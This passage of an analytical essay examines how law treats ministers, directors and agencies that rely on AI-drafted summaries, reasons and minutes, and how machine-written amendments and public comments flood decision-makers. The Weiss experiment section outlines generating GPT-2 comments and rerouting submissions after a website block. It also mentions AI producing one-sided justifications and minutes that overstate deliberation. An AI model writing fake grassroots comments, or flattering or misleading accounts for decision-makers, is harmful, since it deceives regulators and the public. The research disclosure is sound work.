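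In April 2024 all seven judges of the High Court of Australia overturned that ruling. They relied on a line of cases holding that departments may sort and summarise material for ministers, and found nothing in the Migration Act that required a different approach or prescribed how the minister had to receive the information. The lack of an appeal and the seriousness of deportation were important, but they did not settle whether a minister could learn what McQueen had written by reading a summary.

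The High Court accepted that the original letters might have left a different impression than the summary did. But every summary loses something, and McQueen had not argued that this one contained an error or omitted any particular letter. So the court did not have to decide how bad a summary must be before it makes a decision unlawful.

McClure and Theodorakakos (2025), in *To Cut a Long Story Short*, argue that the Federal Court was right and the High Court leaned too far towards efficiency. They think someone making a last plea should be able to persuade the person who decides. Their argument is strongest for pleas like McQueen's. It is weaker for a minister approving a safety standard, who needs to know the objections but has less need to be moved by them.

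### What a summary and draft reasons must do

The High Court of Australia set three conditions for a minister who reads nothing but the department's papers:

- The material must be suitable for summarising. A photograph may not be, for instance.
- The summary must be accurate and give a full account of the essential content.
- If the minister adopts reasons that officials drafted, they must be the minister's actual reasons for the decision.

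Parliament can still require a minister to read particular documents. Five of the judges added that if the department asks a minister to look at a document, the minister must at least consider doing so. The other two doubted that failing to consider this would be enough to overturn a decision.

The department's mistakes count as the minister's. In an earlier case about Aboriginal land, *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), Gerard Brennan wrote that a minister's understanding of a matter depends heavily on the department's. That comes close to giving the department much of the real authority, but he thought it lawful as long as the minister kept control of the process. If officials leave out a fact that the minister has to consider, however, the minister's "ignorance of the facts does not protect the decision". The same would apply to a minister who signs a faulty AI summary in good faith.

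However, the person challenging the decision has to find the fault, and a small one is not enough. In their separate judgment, Jayne Jagot and Robert Beech-Jones said a challenger must show more than that the summary left out some detail, used different words, or differed slightly in emphasis or emotional effect. Many slanted summaries would pass this test, probably including the earlier digest that reduced 900 comments about cost to "some respondents".

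### Decisions made too quickly

Ministers have lost cases when they had too little time to consider a decision. *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), in the Federal Court of Australia, concerned two men whose visa cancellations the court had set aside at 4.15 one afternoon. The government wanted to keep them in detention, so officials prepared new papers and emailed the minister's office about 370 pages on one man at 7.37 p.m. and about 330 pages on the other at 7.43. The minister cancelled the first visa at 8.18 and the second at 8.25, and signed both sets of draft reasons without changes.

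The two submissions and sets of reasons came to 41 pages. At 500 words a page and the reading speed assumed earlier, reading these alone would have taken about 80 minutes, and the minister had 48 at most. The judges held that he had not given the cases proper consideration and ordered the men's release. The department had also told him to decide "after considering all of the material", which made it harder to argue that the summaries were enough.

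The judges stressed that they would need clear evidence before finding that a minister had failed to think about a decision. In this case they had emails, text messages and telephone records timed to the minute.

### Choices that officials may not make

A minister can also break the law by letting officials narrow the choices. In the High Court of Australia's *Davis v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2023), the statute let only the minister, acting personally, replace a tribunal's visa decision with a more favourable one if this was in the public interest. Ministerial instructions told officials to close requests that lacked "unique or exceptional circumstances" without passing them on.

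Isdale (2023) explains in *When Ministerial Decisions Must Be Made Personally* that officials may usually separate strong requests from weak ones. But here they were effectively applying the public-interest test that Parliament had reserved for the minister. The High Court ruled against the instructions by six to one. Simon Steward dissented, reasoning that refusing to pass on a request changed nobody's legal rights.

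*Davis* matters for AI systems that make recommendations. Suppose a statute lets only the minister decide which safety rules it is in the public interest to repeal. An AI system reviews 2,000 rules and sends the minister the 50 it rates most worth repealing. Grouping the rules by subject would probably be fine, but if the rating is a judgement about the public interest, the system has made part of the minister's decision on the 1,950 rules the minister never saw. A court might distinguish this case from *Davis*, because nobody had asked the minister to repeal those rules. Where the law allows the minister to delegate the decision, *Davis* does not prevent the system from making part of it.

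### A letter that nobody had decided to send

In 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including the interest, for about A$839,000. Primerus, a network of law firms, reports that an officer had entered information into a template for bulk letters, had not read the finished letter, and couldn't explain how some of the wording got there. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later said he still owed much of the interest.

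Pintarich argued that the tax office had already decided to waive the interest and could not change its mind. He lost his appeal by two to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The trial judge had found that the office's letter did not reflect the deliberation a decision requires, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018). The Australian Lawyers Alliance's *Computer generated letters and the law* (2019) says the appeal court ruled that he could not rely on the letter because no mental decision lay behind it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to Campbell's *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018).

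A minister who signs a regulation by hand has plainly decided something, even if they haven't read it. *Pintarich* is more relevant to an approval system that publishes a document automatically when a deadline passes, or publishes forty documents after a single click. If the case applied, a government could disown a document that people had relied on by saying that nobody had thought about it. Some statutes avoid this by treating a computer's output as an official's decision.

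### American and Dutch rules

American officials have a similar duty, but the law makes it much harder to investigate whether they met it. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum charges without hearing the evidence or the arguments. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. Lawyers later questioned the Secretary at length about how carefully he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the court said that he should never have been questioned in this way, because judges should not probe an official's mental processes.

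American judges therefore concentrate on the written reasons. Judge Cooper could block the US health department's teen-pregnancy policy without knowing what the official who approved it had read. Judges can catch invented studies this way if someone looks them up. The approach works less well against plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the decision, and a language model can write such reasons in seconds.

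Dutch law deals more directly with outside expertise. Under the General Administrative Law Act, an authority that bases a decision on an outside adviser's investigation must satisfy itself that the adviser investigated carefully. Dutch courts also expect it to check that the adviser's reasoning is understandable and supports the conclusions. The authority doesn't have to redo the adviser's work.

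### A minister who signs in ten minutes

Suppose a law requires a minister to consider objections personally before approving a safety standard for gas heaters, and 600 objections arrive. An AI system writes a 12-page summary and 15 pages of reasons for approval, including the sentence "I have considered the objections". The minister spends ten minutes on the papers and signs. Under Australian law, a court would probably ask these questions:

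1. **Was there a decision?** Yes. The minister knew what they were approving, unlike the tax officer who never read his letter.
2. **Could the minister rely on a summary?** Probably, unless the statute required them to read the objections. The summary would have to include every essential one. If it left out a warning from engineers that the heaters leak in cold weather, the approval could be invalid even though the minister had no way of knowing.
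3. **Were the reasons the minister's own?** This is doubtful. The 27 pages would take about 54 minutes to read, and in ten minutes the minister could get through about five. It is hard to adopt reasons that you haven't read. If the minister actually approved the standard because a colleague had asked for it, the reasons would also be false.
4. **Did the minister really think about it?** Ten minutes for 27 pages would count against them, as the timing did in *Carrascalao*.

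So this approval would be vulnerable, mainly because the minister didn't finish the summary and reasons. If they had spent an hour reading both and agreed with them, it would probably be lawful, provided the summary was good. That would be so even if no person had read any of the objections, whereas Hawke's officials had read McQueen's letters.

### Whether a supplier's model counts as the department

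The High Court let Hawke rely on his department partly because of a passage by the English judge Lord Diplock in *Bushell v Environment Secretary*. He said that departments remain when ministers change, and that Parliament gives powers to a minister who can draw on what the department's civil servants know. The law treats that "collective knowledge" as the minister's own.

A model that a technology company runs is not a servant of the Crown. Its developer may replace it next year, and perhaps nobody in the department knows why it recommended one limit over another. On a literal reading, the information in the model isn't the department's knowledge, so it isn't the minister's either.

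The government could reasonably reply that officials have always used textbooks, consultants and computer programs, and that nobody thinks a minister's knowledge excludes what officials learned from them. If an engineer in the department reads an AI draft, checks it and understands it, the engineer now has that knowledge, and Diplock's reasoning applies as usual. That reasoning is much harder to apply if officials forward the draft without understanding it, because the department has then gained little knowledge to share with the minister.

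The government might not want courts to go further and treat everything in the model as the department's knowledge. If officials had loaded all 600 objections into the system, a challenger could argue that the department knew about the engineers' warning and that the minister was responsible for its omission from the summary. In practice the challenger would win even without that rule, because the department received the warning and the minister had to consider it.

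Boughey, whose article doesn't discuss AI, argues that letting ministers rely on summaries makes sense only if expert, impartial public servants write them. She doesn't doubt that the officials in McQueen's case met that standard. But a royal commission found that officials' failure to give frank advice had contributed to Robodebt, Australia's disastrous automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Two other reports warned that some public servants had become too concerned with whether ministers would accept their advice.

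A language model has no career to worry about, but it can still give one-sided advice, because an official who asks it for reasons to approve a standard will get them. This makes it easier for an official who is eager to please to produce convincing advice that supports what the minister already wanted. The Dutch approach seems a better fit for a supplier's model, because it treats outside advice as something to check and doesn't assume that the department already understands it. It is less clear what a department would have to check. The department could confirm which documents the model received and compare a sample of its summaries with the originals, but it couldn't examine the model's reasoning as it would an engineer's.

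### Proving what a signer considered

McQueen could compare the summary with his own letters, but someone challenging the heater standard would need the summary, the 600 objections and enough time to compare them. It is even harder to prove that the minister didn't read the papers, because the challenger must do so on the balance of probabilities and the minister might not give evidence. The Federal Court of Australia reached its finding on this in McQueen's case because the circumstances were, in its words, "unusual and somewhat bizarre".

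Judges often have little evidence besides timing, which is easy to misread. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), one question was whether Chetcuti had proved that the minister spent only eleven minutes on the papers before cancelling his visa. The papers had reached the minister's desk by 9.16 that morning, but he didn't hear until at least 10.14 that a judge had quashed his earlier decision. Any estimate of how long he spent therefore depended partly on which of these times one counted from.

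This gives ministers an odd incentive, because a minister who reads a draft carefully for half an hour and signs immediately leaves evidence of haste, while one who signs it unread after a week leaves none. Electronic records could help by showing when somebody opened a document and how far they scrolled, although an open page doesn't prove that anyone read it.

Even a successful challenge may change little, because the court usually sends the decision back and leaves the minister free to make the same decision again. Chetcuti won his appeal on 2 July 2019. According to a later judgment reproduced on the legal website Aisles, the minister cancelled his visa again the same day. A government that lost a case over the heater standard could likewise correct the summary, give the minister an afternoon to read it, and approve the same standard. Redoing the decision would be useful if the minister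 noticed the engineers' warning this time.

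## What company law and evidence say about directors who rely on AI papers

The law on how much company directors must read before approving a paper comes mainly from cases about mergers and accounts, all decided before language models existed.

### The Trans Union merger

Trans Union was an American company that leased railway wagons. In September 1980 its chairman and chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, arranged to sell it to the investor Jay Pritzker. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Van Gorkom chose the price of $55 a share by working out how much a buyer could borrow and repay. On a Friday he called a board meeting for noon the next day, without telling most of the directors what it was about.

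Van Gorkom spoke for 20 minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and nobody had written a summary. The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, although neither he nor any other director had read it.

Delaware judges normally apply the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company's interests. In 1985 the court ruled that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves of "all material information reasonably available to them" before voting. It did so even though nobody had accused them of dishonesty and the $55 a share they accepted was 45 per cent above the market price of $38.

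A chief executive in Van Gorkom's position could now have a language model write a summary of the agreement and a valuation overnight. This may raise the standard for directors, since more information is now reasonably available to them. It could also make a badly informed board look well informed. Trans Union's finance chief, Donald Romans, told the directors that his team had been looking for ways to justify a price "rather than to say what the shares are worth". An executive could get the same kind of justification from a model, and it would look far more finished than Romans's rough figures.

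Careless directors are less likely to pay damages than the ruling suggests. Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom* calls it the one case in which Delaware courts made directors with no personal stake pay damages for lack of care. Directors' insurance rates soared, and the state's legislature responded by letting companies rule out such damages in their charters. Most now do, and according to Open Casebook, a Delaware court would probably not impose liability on the same facts today.

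### Whether an AI system can be an expert

Directors can't investigate everything themselves, and by 2010 Delaware had for more than six decades protected directors who rely on experts (Uebler, 2010). Under section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" if they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected if they rely in good faith on "any other person", provided they reasonably believe that the subject is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

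Trans Union's directors claimed this protection and lost. The court held that a report must at least deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance", and that Van Gorkom's presentation did not, because he had never read the agreement he described. An officer who presents an AI-drafted paper without reading it is in much the same position.

An article on Mondaq argues that an AI system cannot be the expert, because it is not a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. On this view, directors must rely on the people who use the system and check its output. California law has a similar list of people on whom directors may rely, and an article on JD Supra asks whether an AI report fits anywhere on it. Delaware's wording seems to support the Mondaq article's reading. The same section requires directors to be "natural persons", so "person" alone can presumably include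 a firm such as Deloitte, but software is neither a natural person nor a firm.

The law professor Katja Langenbucher thinks existing legal categories fit AI badly. In her post for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), she considers treating AI as a technical tool, like a spreadsheet, or as something like a human expert. The board formally decides in both cases, but the rules depend on directors being able to follow an expert's explanation or ask for a better one. In *Ownership and Trust* (2024), she nevertheless rejects a ban on boards using systems whose workings nobody can inspect. She would have courts vary their scrutiny from low to enhanced according to how the board used the AI.

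If Mondaq is right, much depends on how the AI's text reached the director:

- A finance chief has a model draft a paper, checks it and presents it. This is an officer's report, and the protection applies as usual.
- The finance chief forwards the draft unread. Directors who have no reason to suspect this are probably safe, but those who could tell from a few questions that the finance chief did not understand the paper may not be.
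- A director pastes the board's papers into a chatbot and reads only its summary. The officers presented the papers and not the summary, so the director probably has no protection for what the summary left out.

Reliance can also become unreasonable over time. The CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) warns that the protection may do little for a board that adopts an AI system to monitor critical risks, hands over all the oversight and never rechecks whether the reliance is still justified. It expects courts to examine the directors' process, not the quality of the algorithm. These are predictions, and *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk.

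A company can pass a test of process by producing the paperwork without thinking the decision through. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, fear that the European Union's AI Act will encourage this. The Act doesn't regulate boards directly, but it requires companies to document and supervise some of their AI systems. They think judges should keep deferring to directors only where AI informs human judgement and does not replace it. Otherwise the business judgment rule would protect "not discretion, but abdication".

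The problem is likely to appear in board minutes. Trans Union's directors said that they had reserved the right to accept a better offer, but the minutes did not mention this. If someone asks a model to write minutes showing that the board considered the risks, the minutes may describe a more careful discussion than the one that took place.

### The Centro accounts

Australian law is stricter about company accounts. In September 2007 the directors of Centro, a property group, approved accounts that classed about $1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term and omitted guarantees of about US$1.75 billion that the group had given after the balance date. A related company's accounts misclassified another $500 million.

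In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Healey* (2011), Judge John Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia found that all seven directors had breached their duty of care by approving accounts that contained mistakes about the company's debts. He called the directors intelligent, experienced and conscientious, and nobody suggested that they had been dishonest. He accepted that directors may delegate the preparation of accounts, which would presumably include having software draft them. But before adopting the accounts, each director had to read and understand them and compare them with what he already knew about the company. The directors knew or should have known about the debts, and Middleton thought a careful reading would easily have exposed the mistakes.

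Even an accurate AI summary of the accounts would have repeated the wrong classification. A program that checked the arithmetic would have missed the error too, unless someone had given it the loan agreements as well.

The directors also argued that the information about the borrowings had been lost in the large volume of board papers. Clayton Utz's *What does the Centro case mean for directors?* quotes Middleton's reply that a board "can control the information it receives". He said volume could not excuse failing to read the accounts, though it might excuse failing to read "less significant documents". Directors who skim an AI-drafted strategy may therefore have a stronger excuse than those who skim the accounts.

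The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if it is wilful.

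The certificate covers only what the executive knows, so an executive who honestly believed a misleading AI draft would not commit this crime. The Act also requires the same two executives to take responsibility for the company's internal controls and report on whether they work, which matters more here. They vouch for the review chain as well as the document, and they can do so without checking every figure.

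### Directors compared with ministers

| | Australian minister deciding personally | Australian director approving accounts | Delaware director approving a merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must read | Usually a full and accurate summary is enough | The accounts | No set document, but enough to be informed |
| Who may draft | Officials | Management | Officers and outside experts |
| If the signer falls short | The court can set the decision aside, and the minister can usually decide again | The director personally breaks the law and may face a fine or a ban | Damages in theory, but most company charters rule them out |

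Alex Hawke could lawfully have refused Joseph McQueen's plea without reading his letters, while a Centro director could not approve the accounts without reading them. This difference may reflect the kind of document involved rather than a stricter standard in company law, since McQueen's letters were evidence for a decision and the accounts were the directors' own statement to shareholders. The accounts are more like the draft reasons that Hawke signed, and the High Court did insist that such reasons be the minister's own. I think the consequences differ more, because a Centro director was held personally responsible for not reading and a minister generally is not.

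### How boards use AI

The better evidence on boards comes from business schools and directors' institutes, and there is little of it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* draws on conversations with more than 50 board chairs, vice-chairs and committee heads between June and September 2024. Some had used AI for personal tasks, but very few had made it part of their board work. A small group used language models to prepare for meetings. INSEAD Knowledge's *Adult Supervision* surveyed directors from 83 mostly large firms and found that many had tried to learn about generative AI. The questionnaire went out through LinkedIn and to INSEAD's executive students, who are probably keener to learn than most directors.

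Private use may be more common. NTU Singapore (2026) reported a business academic's view that many directors may quietly use public chatbots to prepare for meetings. If so, a chair may not know whether colleagues have read the papers or only a summary.

Chatbots could still help directors who would otherwise read very little. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD told the Institute of Directors' *Aye, robot* that AI could narrow the information gap between boards and managers. Managers send unwieldy packs of papers that directors may lack the time or inclination to study. A director can ask a chatbot for the information about debt in the packs, though the answer won't cover what managers left out.

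Institute of Directors NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* describes a family company that consulted a non-voting AI system about a €140 million plan to automate two plants. The speaker who presented the case called the AI and the directors "two unreliable narrators that keep each other honest". They can correct each other only if they tend to make different mistakes.

### Experiments with executives and simulated boards

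*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on replacing colleagues with a chatbot. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then forecast the price again.

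| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to peers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | up $5.11 | down $2.20 |
| Accuracy after consulting | worse than before | better than before |
| Forecasts given to the decimal point | more common | less common |

The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. Their explanations for the results include ChatGPT extrapolating Nvidia's past rise, executives deferring to its detailed answers, and people in groups moderating their views to avoid looking naive. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

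I trust the result on optimism more than the one on accuracy. Everyone forecast the same stock, so if Nvidia had soared that month, the more optimistic forecasters would have seemed more skilled. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no current market data, which many chatbots can now look up. The researchers suggest using AI first and then debating its findings with colleagues, which is closer to what a board would do, but no group did both.

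The optimism may come partly from the models. Notes on a January 2026 talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) describe tests in which language models' average forecasts of share returns were too high. Asking people for a range of outcomes makes them less optimistic, but it did not make the models less optimistic, and pointing them to that research did little. The models were also too pessimistic about the best outcomes. A board paper with the same faults would give a central estimate that was too high and a best case that was too low, so directors could not correct it by lowering every figure.

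*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* reports a test by INSEAD and the Wharton School in which a human board and a simulated board of several AI agents discussed the same business case. The agents followed normal board procedure, and evaluators rated the AI board's performance on eight criteria. The ratings were strong enough for the Institute of Directors to ask Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton, who led the study, whether this was the end for human directors. But rating a discussion can't show whether the decision would have made money. Language models are also good at sounding thorough, and evaluators could easily reward that.

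The article also cites a poll in which 94 per cent of 500 chief executives thought AI could give better advice than at least one of their directors. This is weak evidence about boards as a whole, because a chief executive with nine excellent directors and one poor one would agree.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Nvidia experiment with 2026 models, which might be less optimistic or merely more persuasive.

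### Managers who supervise AI's work at Anthropic

Some managers already oversee work that AI largely does. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic produced this figure itself, using its own models to make the ratings. It had earlier reported that its engineers were shipping on average eight times as much code as before, but The Decoder, in *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, considered the real productivity gain unclear.

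Anthropic's managers are better placed than most to supervise AI because they know how it fails and can run its code to see if it works. Directors who approve an AI-drafted strategy may wait years to find out whether it works. The pace of change is harder for anyone to handle. A board that reviewed its reliance on AI every January would have found AI leading almost none of the work at the start of 2026, and by the next review AI could have been leading a quarter of it for months.

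## Machine-written amendments, comments and filings in bulk

A company board can limit how much paper it receives, as Judge Middleton pointed out in the Centro case, but parliaments and regulators have less control. A parliamentary chair usually has to put every valid amendment to a vote, and a US agency that proposes a rule has to consider every relevant public comment. A program can now write thousands of amendments or comments for almost nothing, and these bodies still have to deal with them.

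### The Italian Senate's 82 million amendments

In September 2015 the Italian Senate was debating a reform that would have replaced it with a much weaker chamber of regional representatives. Roberto Calderoli, a Northern League senator and a vice-president of the Senate, tabled 82,730,460 amendments to the bill. According to The Local's *82 million amendments stall Renzi's reform* (2015), he used a program that produced each amendment by changing a letter or a full stop. He boasted that he had probably beaten all the records. The rules required officials to print every amendment on a separate sheet, which would have used 412 tonnes of paper.

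He later withdrew about 10 million of them, The Local reported. On 29 September the Senate's president, Pietro Grasso, disposed of the remaining 72 million in one ruling. He declared them "irricevibili", meaning that the Senate would not receive them. The official record, Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2015), shows that he chose this word over "inadmissible" because inadmissibility is a judgement on an amendment's content, and he had not examined the content. He said that examining it would take about 17 years. Even working day and night, the Senate would then have only six seconds for each of the 85 million amendments he was counting.

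Grasso rejected the amendments on the basis of his duty to keep to the Senate's timetable, and said that examining them would let anyone block parliament indefinitely. He could have rejected them for lacking handwritten signatures, but chose not to because a committee had already accepted some 500,000 unsigned amendments from the same party.

Opposition senators thought the ruling was the more dangerous precedent. Senator Crimi of the Five Star Movement asked who would set the limit next time, since a chair with one day might refuse 1,000 amendments and one with a few hours might refuse 100. Grasso answered that Five Star had submitted 117 amendments and the League 85 million, and that the difference was objective. That difference justifies his ruling, but it would not help a chair decide whether to refuse 5,000 amendments.

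Blitz Quotidiano's *Senato, Grasso taglia i 75 milioni di emendamenti Lega* counted about 383,500 amendments left after the ruling. The governing side also had a device that Italians call a "kangaroo". Senator Cociancich proposed an amendment that rewrote the bill's first article. If it passed, other amendments to that article would lapse automatically. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the amendment could remove 19 secret votes that had survived Grasso's cuts and that the government might well have lost. A device for clearing away trivial amendments could therefore remove serious ones too.

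### Canada's sustainable jobs bill

In late 2023, Conservative members of a Canadian parliamentary committee proposed 19,600 amendments to Bill C-50, an 18-page bill about preparing energy workers for the move to clean technology. In a debate recorded by openparliament.ca (2023), a Bloc Québécois member asked how so many were humanly possible and whether the Conservatives had used AI.

Nobody has established that the Conservatives used AI to write the amendments. CTV News' *Liberals accuse Conservatives of using AI for amendments to jobs bill* quotes Steven MacKinnon, the government's House leader, calling them "robo-amendments created by AI" and claiming that the Conservatives had admitted it. The Conservative critic Shannon Stubbs had denied it to a committee a few weeks earlier. The energy minister, Jonathan Wilkinson, complained that the Conservatives had repeated the same amendment for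 section after section, according to openparliament.ca. If so, they could have produced the amendments with a template. Calderoli used a program to produce thousands of times as many in 2015.

The House of Commons ordered the committee to begin clause-by-clause review of the bill at a set hour, which cut off a debate that was still under way, according to the record on openparliament.ca. About 200 amendments then reached the full House in April 2024. At 15 minutes a vote, 207 separate votes would have taken almost 52 hours. The Speaker, Greg Fergus, grouped the amendments into at most 64 votes, or 16 hours. He cited rulings made in 2012 by Andrew Scheer, who was Speaker at the time and had become the Conservatives' House leader by 2024.

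### False comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The proposal received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

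Both sides of the debate produced fake comments. An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 49 cents each. It also sent half a million fake letters to Congress. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million comments against repeal, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million opposing it.

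Investigators established this from company records. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* describes an advertising firm that claimed its adverts had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign. The firm had copied about 1.4 million of the names and contact details from a data breach, and most of the rest from an earlier campaign. Internal documents showed that the industry wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which the commission approved three to two. Three other firms, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay $4.4 million. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

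Earlier researchers had only the text of the comments. They could tell that most were copies because the senders had swapped synonyms in and out of a fixed sentence. Eight phrases with three alternatives each give 6,561 versions of one sentence. But text analysis was a poor way to tell who was cheating. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (Weiss) cites a count of only about 5 million comments in favour of net neutrality, whereas the attorney general later attributed 9.3 million fake ones to that side. Her figures are more credible because her office had the companies' documents.

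### Weiss's machine-written Medicaid comments

In October 2019 Max Weiss tested whether anyone would notice better fakes. Idaho had asked the federal government to let it add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the public could comment on a government website. Weiss proceeded as follows:

1. He collected 18,896 comments on similar proposals from 17 states and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with Idaho's.
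2. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on these comments. It produced 179,034 new ones.
3. He read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that were most coherent and relevant.
4. A program submitted them over four days from an old laptop. The website appeared to block the laptop after 897 comments, so he sent the rest through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt.
5. When the comment period closed, he told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them. He had put a short tag at the end of each so that officials could check.

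His comments made up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 that the agency received. He then asked 108 online workers who had passed a test on easier examples whether comments came from a person or a program. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

The result is a little weaker than it looks, because Weiss threw away about half of the comments he read, the survey used only comments under 500 characters, and the judges were not officials who read such comments for a living. But the model was tiny by today's standards, and a current one's output would probably not need sorting by hand. In *'Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that the net neutrality fraud came to light because it was crude, and that AI would make the next one harder to detect.

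### The southern California air-quality vote

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air for 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against two rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Before the vote it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them. An agenda item usually draws fewer than ten comments.

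The Los Angeles Times found through public records that the emails had come through CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Matt Klink, a consultant, had hired CiviClick and publicly took credit. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he did not say who had paid for the campaign.

The headline of GovTech's republished version of the investigation, *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, claims more about the part AI played than the evidence supports. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has denied using AI to write the messages, though his company does sell AI tools for personalising letters. He says the company contacted more than half a million people. If so, about 4 per cent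 of them sent a message, which is not implausible for a list of people who had joined campaigns before.

It is also unclear how many of the emails were false. The district contacted 172 named senders and five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. The Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article, correctly calls these three people "a majority of respondents", but even if the five were a random sample, the share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. There were other suspicious signs. Several messages that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, and one thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written.

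The emails may still have affected the result, since two changed votes would have passed the rules. People inside the agency told the newspaper the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and Klink said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules.

Similar complaints have followed elsewhere:

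- In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named in them had not sent them. CiviClick had run that campaign too.
- In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails in their names against rules on gas appliances. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reported in October that the group behind the campaign was claiming victory, because regulators had recommended delaying the rules.
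- In Ohio, officials have received a flood of apparently fake messages against renewable energy, and some people want a crackdown, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

No one has shown that a language model wrote the messages in any of these cases. The proven or alleged wrong is that somebody used real people's names without their consent, which does not require AI.

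### Officials who answer with AI

An agency that receives 20,000 letters may have a program read them. Ascher points out in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that US agencies must respond adequately to significant comments, roughly those that raise a point that could change the rule, and that a court can strike down a rule if they don't. An interest group could now have one model write 500 letters, and the agency could have another summarise them and draft the replies. The official who signs the final rule would then be responding to letters that may not come from real people, using reasons that nobody in the agency wrote.

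This may do little harm as far as arguments are concerned. Weiss found that the largest clusters in his 1,001 comments made about six kinds of argument, such as that people would lose coverage or that the state would pay more for administration, so an official who read a good example of each would miss little.

Weiss's program invented a social worker with 35 years in Idaho and a diabetic parent whose daughter had high blood pressure. Even an accurate digest of the comments would falsely report that social workers and patients had described hardship. A small number of comments can matter. ACUS's *Mass, Computer Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for the US body that advises agencies on procedure, describes a congressional inquiry into comments to the financial regulator from "an Army veteran, a Marine veteran, a single mom, and a couple of retirees". Witnesses alleged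 that advocacy groups had sent the comments in the names of people who had never seen them or did not exist, though others dispute this.

Ascher isn't sure that sorting tools meet his condition that checking should take less effort than doing the work. He suggests that an agency could test a tool by running it on the comments from a past rulemaking and comparing the result with its own analysis at the time, or by seeing whether the tool picks up new comments that staff already consider significant.

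Both tests have limits. A tool that finds all 60 significant comments in an old record could still have a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent, because the sample is small. If the rate is 5 per cent and the next rule attracts 50 significant comments, there is a 92 per cent chance that the tool will overlook at least one, which may be enough for a lawsuit. Agencies also publish their replies to old comments, so a model may have seen the answers in training. Comparing the tool's results with the comments that staff noticed cannot reveal the ones that staff missed.

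### Whether AI helps people who are seldom heard

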